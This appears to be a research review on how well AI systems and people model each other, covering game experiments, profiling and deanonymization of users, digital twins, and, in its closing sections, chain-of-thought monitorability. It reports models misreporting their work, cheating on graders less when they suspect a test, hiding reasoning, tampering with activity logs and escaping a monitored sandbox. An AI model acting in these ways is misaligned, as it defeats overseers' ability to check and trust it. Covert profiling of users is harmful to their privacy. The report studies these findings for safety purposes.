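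The last study checked whether GPT-4o reasoned consistently from actions to preferences and back. For example, the researchers asked GPT-4o what Jason probably likes if he walks to the basket. They then put its answer back into the original problem and checked whether GPT-4o predicted that he would walk to the basket. It often did not, so its explanations of behaviour and its predictions did not come from the same process.

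The low correlation in the film festival result could be partly due to a real difference between the two settings. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking fifty steps, so a sensible person might predict different choices. But that difference can't explain the failure to reason consistently within a single setting. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately avoided using human answers as the standard, so it is also unclear how consistent people would be. They ran the tests on one model in November 2024 and expected others to do similarly.

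The two studies can both be right because they use different definitions. Babarczy and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's answers could pass for a person's, while Muchovej and colleagues wanted to know what produces the answers. Muchovej and colleagues would credit a system with a theory of mind even if its ideas about people were strange, as long as it applied them consistently, but not if it gave humanlike answers for unconnected reasons. Street and colleagues note that the field has never agreed on whether having a theory of mind requires a model to match only human behaviour or also the computation behind it.

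For judging whether AI systems understand people better than people understand AI systems, the stricter definition is closer to Brunnermeier's, which requires an answer to hold up when circumstances change. By that standard, GPT-4o understood Jason poorly. But a system can do harm without a general theory of people. A con artist only needs to know how people behave in the situations his con creates, and narrow patterns might be enough for that.

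### Working, shirking and getting caught

Games avoid some of this dispute because a player who misreads the opponent loses points. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games.

The first was the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and, at the same time, an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does well by working when there is an inspection and shirking when there isn't, while the employer wants to catch the employee shirking. The people and the models all played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect, so players did worse if they stuck to any fixed habit.

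A player's score alone doesn't show how the player reasons, because different methods can earn the same score. The researchers therefore compared several formulas for choosing a move to see which best predicted each group's round-by-round choices.

The simplest is reinforcement learning, in which a player repeats whatever has paid off and has no picture of the employer at all. In fictitious play, the employee keeps an estimate *p* of the chance of an inspection and updates it after each round:

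*p*(new) = *p* + *η*(*x* − *p*),

where *x* is 1 if the employer inspected and 0 if not, and *η* sets how fast the employee learns. If *p* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.2, an inspection raises *p* to 0.6. The third formula, influence play, also allows for the employee's effect on the employer. An employee who has just shirked expects the employer to take note and become more likely to inspect, so *p* goes up for that reason too. A second number, *κ*, sets how much weight this gets. A player whose choices fit only with a substantial *κ* is behaving as if the employer has a model of them.

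| Player | Average payoff (0 to 1) | Best-fitting formula |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict the employer first | 0.56 | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, told to predict first | 0.50 | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | None better than fixed odds |
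| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to predict first | 0.45 | Influence play |

GPT-5's performance did not differ significantly from that of the people. The older models did badly until the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. Before that instruction, DeepSeek, for example, shirked in almost 99% of rounds.

All three models earned more with the instruction, but this is weak evidence that it made them think about the employer, because their predictions of the employer's moves were mostly poor. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models switch more often.

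The formula that best fits a model's choices can still describe its behavior poorly. Reinforcement learning fit GPT-4.1's choices better than the alternatives, but a simulated player that used it worked in 59% of rounds, while the real GPT-4.1 worked in 5%. Influence play described GPT-5 much better, reproducing how often it worked and how much it earned, but not how often it switched choices.

### Rock, paper, scissors

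The second game was rock–paper–scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. To beat each program, a player has to reason exactly one level further. When models played, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models are biased towards some of the usual words.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. Its score rose as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly. Sohail and colleagues fitted a model that estimates how deeply a player thinks the opponent is reasoning in each round. By this measure, GPT-5 usually settled one level above each program. People did so clearly only against the shallowest program, which fits Camerer and colleagues' estimate that people typically reason about one and a half steps ahead.

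However, the people had three seconds to make each move, while GPT-5 is a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. With more time, people might have narrowed the gap. The link between depth of reasoning and winning is also weak. The researchers had to leave out 45% of rounds because no single level of reasoning stood out, and players who matched their opponent's depth more often did not score reliably higher. GPT-5 clearly led in the game, but it is unclear how much of its lead came from deeper reasoning about the opponent.

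### Reading an opponent from the evidence

Many games can't measure how many steps ahead a language model reasons, because players who reason to different depths make the same move. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which nearly every depth up to ten leads to a different move. In one, two players each pick a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's gets 24 extra, and one whose number is 1 below gets 8 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent picks 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50.

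When told how deeply the opponent reasoned, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 picked the right number in about nine out of ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in about half, and when it was wrong, it was nearly always off by one step. Ten steps of reasoning is far more than people manage in experiments.

These models can easily do the arithmetic of "I think that you think", but a real opponent does not announce how deeply they are thinking. The models had more trouble when they had to work out that depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves. They still got 80% to 90% right in the number game. In an auction, they got only 10% to 18% exactly right, though most of their answers were within one level. In a bargaining game, they got less than 3% right and were rarely even close.

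Memory may help AI systems model other minds. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet play Texas Hold'em against one another in 20 sessions of 100 hands. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. Their notes began with labels such as "aggressive player" and progressed to predictions of what an opponent would do, and sometimes to what the opponent thought of them. Agents with notes also departed from textbook play more often, and in 12% to 18% of hands they bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold. Lin and Hou found no opponent models or bluffs of this kind among agents without notes.

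The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks. Claude Sonnet was both the model playing and the model rating the agents' depth of reasoning, and it based those ratings at least partly on the agents' notes. An agent that could not write notes may have had some idea of its opponents but nowhere to record it. The notes were also not very accurate. Of 56 descriptions of how an opponent played, 55% were right about the direction in which that opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is not significantly better than guessing. However, the more emphatic descriptions tended to be of opponents who really were unusual.

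Still, the agents changed how they played after writing their notes. An assistant that stores notes about its users, as ChatGPT does, could also act on a confident but wrong description of a user.

### Characters, programs and people

A character in a story has no thoughts beyond those the author gave them and can't be asked what they think, as a real person could, so the right answer is whatever the author or the annotators decided. One FANToM conversation shows how this can go wrong. Collin describes a family tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina comes in, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. The test question is whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina wasn't there when he described it. A model that answered yes because Collin had mistaken Nina for Elena was marked wrong.

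Spectator tests are better at revealing failures than at confirming success. A model that assumes Nathaniel knows a story he never heard will probably make the same mistake in a group chat at work. But a model that answers correctly might still fail to notice the problem without being prompted, as Wagner and colleagues warned. Street and colleagues point out the same gap in autistic people, who often pass explicit tests of theory of mind but have difficulty applying it spontaneously.

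The games need no annotators, but they did not test the models against people. Both opponents in Sohail's study were programs, although the researchers told the human players that they were facing another person. GPT-5 could find and exploit the pattern in a program's moves, but it is unclear how well it would cope with a person, who may get bored, change plans halfway through or play a favourite move out of superstition. The poker agents had a different advantage, because every opponent was a copy of the same model.

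These players also didn't have to change anyone's mind, as they would in the persuasion game Moore and colleagues designed. None of the tests measured how well a model understands a particular living person. To measure that, a researcher would have to have the model predict what someone will say or do, and then check with that person.

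## How well can AI systems read and predict a particular person?

A language model can often use a few forum posts to work out where someone lives and roughly how old they are. Predicting what that person will choose is much harder, and AI systems do it best for questions similar to ones the person has already answered. A language model's internal picture of its user affects its replies but may not be accurate.

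### A hook turn in Melbourne

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 guessed that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common. The researchers also tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right for 85.5% of personal details, including 98% for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income.

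The Reddit users never confirmed the details inferred about them. The researchers decided the right answers by reading the profiles themselves and, unlike GPT-4, could see which forums the comments came from. They scored only the details they were fairly sure of, which came to 1,066 of a possible 4,160. The 85.5% therefore shows how often GPT-4 agreed with a well-informed reader when the text contained enough clues, and it is little evidence of how GPT-4 would do on the other three-quarters of the details.

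More recent systems can name a person from their online profile. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They gave the agent a summary of each user's profile, with the links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent searched the web and named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, so most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify. In a more realistic test on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent probably identified nine of the scientists.

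An agent given a person's name can gather even more. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that used only a name and an affiliation to assemble a profile with more than 90% factual accuracy, in under ten minutes and for less than $3. Much of that work is looking up facts rather than inferring them.

Lermen and colleagues think the main change is the lower cost. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but few people would pay one to spend hours on every stranger in a forum.

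A chatbot can also learn about a person by asking questions. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly trying to find out the other party's age, sex and location, and its guesses were right 59% of the time. The other party was also GPT-4, playing a person and instructed not to reveal those details, so accuracy might be higher or lower with real users.

### Spouses, friends and Facebook Likes

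A guess about someone's personality is harder to check than a guess about their address. Researchers usually compare a judge's ratings with the person's own answers to a questionnaire, so a judge who sees something the person won't admit gets no credit for it.

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a statistical model's judgments of people's personalities with those of their friends, family and colleagues. The 86,220 people in the sample were Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model predicted their scores from the pages they had Liked, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with their own answers. For human judges the average was 0.49, ranging from 0.27 for work colleagues to 0.58 for spouses. The model needed about 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend and 300 to beat a spouse.

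The comparison somewhat favored the model. It had learned from thousands of other users' Likes and questionnaires, while the human judges filled in a cruder, ten-item form. But the model's ratings also predicted some outcomes outside the questionnaire, such as drug use, better than the humans' ratings did, so the scoring probably doesn't fully explain its lead.

Language models need no such training, but the early ones were less accurate. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people's personalities from their Facebook posts, with an average correlation of 0.29. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot reached 0.44 when instructed to draw out information about personality, but only 0.22 in a more natural conversation. If the studies are roughly comparable,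 the chatbot judged people about as well as a friend would when it interviewed them, but no better than a colleague would when it just chatted. Both studies used models now several generations old.

### Reading the user from inside the network

To train the probes that read a user's attributes from Llama-2-Chat's activations, Chen and colleagues ran thousands of made-up conversations through the model, each with a label such as the user's age group. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the activations at the last word, a list *x* of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe is a matching list of weights, *θ*. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

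*p* = *σ*(*θ* · *x*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training adjusts the weights until *p* is high for, say, older adults and low for everyone else. The language model itself does not change.

To change the model's internal representation of the user, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message. They pushed the activations in the direction of a probe's weights while the model wrote its reply. They did this with 30 questions for each attribute, steering the model to represent the user as, for example, male for one reply and female for another. GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the settings at least 93% of the time.

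They also built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings next to the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it, and after six turns the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time. All 19 had at least a college degree, and at least 17 were in the "adult" age group.

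The dashboard was more informative about the chatbot's behaviour than about the user. It wrongly showed one man as female, but this matched how the chatbot treated him, since it kept suggesting dresses. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

*How High Is 0.6?* gives a further reason to doubt the accuracy of Chen's probes. A classifier given only the wording of conversations did worse when it was trained on ones written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama. Some of the clues it used therefore came from the writing style of the model playing the user.

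Holmov and colleagues found a much larger drop with real conversations. Probes trained on messages that stated the user's attributes outright scored about 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 at recovering what a model had inferred from ordinary chats.

Their own method asks a model multiple-choice questions about the user after a real conversation. It then compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers and feeds them to a second copy of the model that is not given the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Probes on the 128 numbers scored about 0.7 on ordinary conversations. In Llama 3.1, altering these numbers flipped the model's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for altering the full activations and 13% for a random change.

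The edits also changed the stories the model wrote and the films it recommended, which is good evidence that it has a user model that affects what it does. The edits were not very precise, since changing one attribute also flipped the model's answers about other attributes 37% of the time. The scores measure how well the researchers recovered the model's beliefs about its users, but nobody checked with the users whether those beliefs were correct.

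### How often do people agree with themselves?

People do not always give the same answer twice, so a system's accuracy at predicting their answers needs to be compared with how consistently they repeat them. For example, if a woman tells an interviewer that she has hardly any confidence in the press, and two weeks later says she has some, a prediction of "some" would be wrong the first time and right the second.

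Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made this comparison for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. They also filled in surveys, played games for money, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model various parts of this material and asked it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answer it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The table below shows results from a revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The last column is calculated from the others.

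| Basis for the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The share of the possible gain is

(accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3).

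*How High Is 0.6?* proposes the same kind of calculation for probes, with a floor that a simple method can reach and a ceiling set by the available information. Without the floor, a score can mislead. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that Park's original simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. But on the revised figures, a program that gave everyone the most common answer would score 75% on that scale.

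A system could also predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them, though none of Park's systems did. If someone says yes to a question 80% of the time and no the rest, two of their answers will agree only 68% of the time, but a system that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

Claude clearly learned something about these individuals from the interviews and surveys, but doing so may not require much insight into people. A conventional statistical model that used demographics and other survey answers scored 72.6%, almost the same as Claude, though it had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to the same questions. Qwen, an open model, scored 75.2% when it had both that training and the interviews.

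The extra information did not help with the games, where participants decided how to share or risk real money. The simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. A system that expects people to be more rational than they are could easily misjudge how someone behaves when tired, angry or generous.

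### Digital twins on new questions

Companies now sell "digital twins", language models that answer as particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of real people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 studies with 1,784 participants in total, they then asked both the people and their twins new questions about topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation.

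The study scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that is one point off scores 0.83. The study also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
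| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 the model scored without any information about the person. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but their correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. These results come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.23.

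Park's results look much better partly because the answers were easier to predict. Knowing from a survey how often someone goes to church helps more in guessing what they think about prayer in schools than in guessing whether they'd share a particular news story. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a study of what Democrats and Republicans think the other side thinks of them, where knowing a person's party should help. Newer models and richer information improved some of the results, but not reliably enough to replace many human answers.

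Another approach is to train a model on human behaviour in general. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models did. Critics mostly object to calling it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that doesn't think could produce the same answers as one that does.

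Someone who only wants good predictions may not care about that objection. But although Centaur is good at predicting what people do in experiments, the twins that Peng and colleagues built on it were worse than those built on GPT at predicting what a particular person would say. The older Llama model underneath Centaur or the unfamiliar format of the questions may explain this.

### Why averages are easier

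If 60% of a town wants a bypass, a system that assigns "yes" to a random 60% of residents gets the town's average exactly right but is right about a given resident only 52% of the time. Wang and colleagues make the same point by imagining simulated answers shuffled among the participants. The average would stay the same, but you could no longer tell from the answers who thinks what.

Errors about individuals can also cancel out. If a system overestimates one neighbour's support for the bypass and underestimates another's, its average may still be right. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so Peng's twins could still get averages wrong. Their averages differed significantly from the human averages on 105 of 164 measures.

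AI systems can predict groups fairly well without data on any individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and was trained without interviews or individual records. The model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model using demographics and 82.9% for Claude Opus 5. A campaign choosing a slogan for pensioners could use predictions like these, but they would be much less useful to a chatbot trying to work out what would persuade one pensioner.

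### When a stereotype looks like insight

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user says that they lift heavy weights at the gym, and a language model has to fill in a Wikipedia-style fact box about them. It puts "male" under gender. The model would have given the same answer for a woman who wrote that sentence, though a man who wrote it may be impressed that the model seemed to work out his gender.

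An AI system's guesses about a person are right often enough to look like knowledge of that person. Peng's digital twins, which were AI models of particular people, were each given 500 of the person's answers, but their responses were closer to those of a model that knew only the person's demographics than to the person's own. The twins' responses also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 measures. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a test on university staff could overstate a system's accuracy.

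One way to tell insight from stereotype is to compare two people with the same demographics. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A system given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one given more information might predict 3 and 5. The second pair of predictions is no more accurate on average, but it shows which person feels less in control. That could be enough for someone deciding whom to target.

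An AI system can harm a person as much by stereotyping them as by reading them accurately. In Chen's study, the dashboard's readings were less accurate for women than for men, and some women found that they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

### What memory adds

An assistant with long-term memory can collect the kind of material that helped Park's simulations. His interviews averaged about 6,500 words, and someone who uses a chatbot every day could type that much in a few weeks. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, so an assistant's short notes might keep much of what is useful for prediction.

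However, people talk to assistants about whatever they need help with rather than a balanced list of topics, so an assistant might know a great deal about someone's job interviews and nothing about their marriage. Going by Park's and Peng's results, it would probably predict well on subjects close to what the user has discussed and poorly on others. A wrong note in the assistant's memory could also affect every later conversation until the user finds and deletes it.

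Memory would also help a system that was trying to deceive its user. *Language Models Model Us*, a post on an online forum, points out that keeping up a sophisticated deception takes a good model of what the listener believes, because one unbelievable claim can lose the listener's trust. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has a record of what it told the user and how they reacted. Park's and Peng's simulations used material that researchers had collected for the purpose, so they don't show how well an assistant could predict someone from its own notes. Comparing an assistant's predictions with its memory on and off would show how much the notes help.

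## How well can humans predict and read AI systems?

People can try to predict an AI system by generalising from its earlier answers, reading its written reasoning, examining its activations or testing it. Most users have only the earlier answers, and they often draw the wrong conclusions from them. Developers can use all four methods and know far more, but recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down and often detect when they may be in a test.

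### From one answer to the next

A client whose accountant has sorted out a complicated tax return will trust him to add up a restaurant bill, and with people this kind of inference is usually right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make the same kind of inference about language models. They showed participants whether a model had answered one question correctly, then asked whether they expected the model to answer a different question correctly. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

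People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the pattern people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes led them to trust it too widely. In this narrow setting, people's judgments were also regular enough for text-analysis software to predict how they would misjudge a model.

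Users misjudge individual answers too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal confidence in each answer with people's confidence after reading the answer and the model's explanation. People overestimated how often the model was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, which its usual explanations had left out, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

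Both studies tested ordinary people on models that are now old, but specialists can make similar mistakes. In November 2026, a researcher who writes online as peralice had just published a post about models that keep cheating (taking shortcuts the task's designer did not intend) even when they are obviously in a test. Four days later a counterexample appeared, which peralice (2026) described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

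The new model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, cheated so rarely on most of peralice's tests that Anthropic seemed to have solved the problem. When the grading software flagged some runs, peralice skimmed the model's account of its work and at first blamed the software, but Fable had misreported its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. A plausible explanation had misled an expert, much as it misled Steyvers's participants, although the expert could check the explanation against the code.

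### Treating a chatbot as a person

People have a lifetime of practice at predicting other people, and they apply it to chatbots. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Two-thirds thought it had at least some capacity for experience, and people who used it more tended to rate that capacity higher.

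Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, argue that people and AI systems model each other differently. People attribute mental states to the system that, in Yin's view, it does not have, while the system builds a statistical model of what people do. This is a position paper with no new data. Even if a chatbot has no mental states, treating it as if it did could still help people predict its behavior.

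People can often predict what a language model will do by expecting it to act like a person. Because it learned from human writing, it will usually answer a friendly question in a friendly way and apologise when a user complains. This approach fails where the model differs from a person. A person who explains a proof clearly has usually understood it, and a person who explains their own decision can usually remember something about making it, but neither assumption is safe with a language model.

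The title of peralice's post was originally "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment cast doubt on the diagnosis. A paranoid person would presumably be on guard everywhere, yet Fable still exploited a flawed grader in a task from a standard benchmark.

Language models learn about people from data about people, but users also base their understanding of language models largely on experience with people, so that understanding describes people rather than models. More conversation with a model does not necessarily correct it. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked with AI agents on a shared task in real time. Letting both sides send messages sometimes lowered the team's performance, and participants reported a heavier mental workload.

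### Reasoning in writing

Most leading models now work through hard problems in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and developers often have another AI system read it, along with a record of the model's actions, to catch misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

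A model's written reasoning is a good guide to its thinking only if the model needs to write its thoughts down and does not tailor them to its readers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing as their basic ability to predict text improved, and some changes to their architecture also strengthened this skill. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. The researchers consider both measures imperfect, but the results together suggest that reasoning will get harder to monitor as models become more capable.

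AISI used mathematics problems to test how much models can do without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had got past problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, notes a similar jump for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Planning to mislead someone is a different task from solving equations, but it can take a person much less than 40 minutes, as when a salesman decides which drawback to leave out.

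When AISI told models to keep particular content out of their written reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use. Developers can also overlook this ability. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning text, which nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not exist.

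Training can make a model less open without anyone intending it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't openly mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts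 even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not produce a model Google released, so the exact rates may not carry over. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

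Written reasoning still reveals a good deal. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning made plain what they were doing. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. However, its technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

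A monitor that cannot rely on a model's reasoning has to judge the model by its actions. AISI tested such a monitor by having models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. With the weakest protections, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

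### Turning activations into words

Investigators who do not trust what a model writes can examine its activations. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how those parts together produce behaviour. Lindsey says that over the past year the team has turned towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

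A complete account has proved difficult, and Lindsey thinks that safety work cannot wait for one. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors need another source of evidence. People investigating recent incidents also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

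By Brunnermeier's definition, a team can understand a model well enough for its purpose without a complete explanation, just as doctors understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it before they knew how it worked. A team checking whether a model has noticed that it is being tested needs only a reliable sign of that, and translating the model's activations into text may provide one.

A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may first have to work out "Texas" before it can answer "Austin", and it need not write that step down. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is meant to reveal such steps. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a later layer would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. Researchers average these tables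 over many positions in many texts to get one fixed conversion for each layer, which turns that layer's activations into words that indicate the concepts the model is representing.

Some positions give very noisy tables, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a modified version that sorts the activations into clusters, averages each cluster separately and mostly discards those that give poor readings. It recovered the intermediate steps in models' reasoning more reliably than the original. They present this as an early, informal result.

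Researchers at Anthropic have also trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in plain English, a method they call activation oracles. This lets an investigator ask a question directly instead of interpreting a list of words. But the oracle is a language model too, and it might give a fluent answer that the activations do not support. An investigator can check an answer by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the answer implies. Chen and colleagues did a similar test when they altered a chatbot's representation of its user.

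Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text in some of the monitors it runs on its models. Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### When a model suspects a test

In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the finding. The awareness undermines a test only if it changes the model's behavior. Anthropic asks Claude to behave as it otherwise would, even when it thinks it might be in a test.

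AI models sometimes behave differently when the prompt identifies a task as a test. In the experiment behind peralice's post, Claude models worked on a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without it and 7% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop of 27 points is hard to attribute to chance.

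This makes good results hard to interpret. In AISI's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. How reassuring this is depends on whether a model that would sabotage research elsewhere would also have done so in the test.

Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in half of all tests when it suspects nothing. It would pass ten tests in a row only about once in 1,000 tries, so ten passes would be strong evidence that a model is safe. Now suppose that it suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing one test is

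0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98,

and its chance of passing ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A safe model would pass too, so the results would barely distinguish the two. Even after 100 tests, the unsafe model would still have a 13% chance of a perfect record. This is a worst case, and AISI's finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

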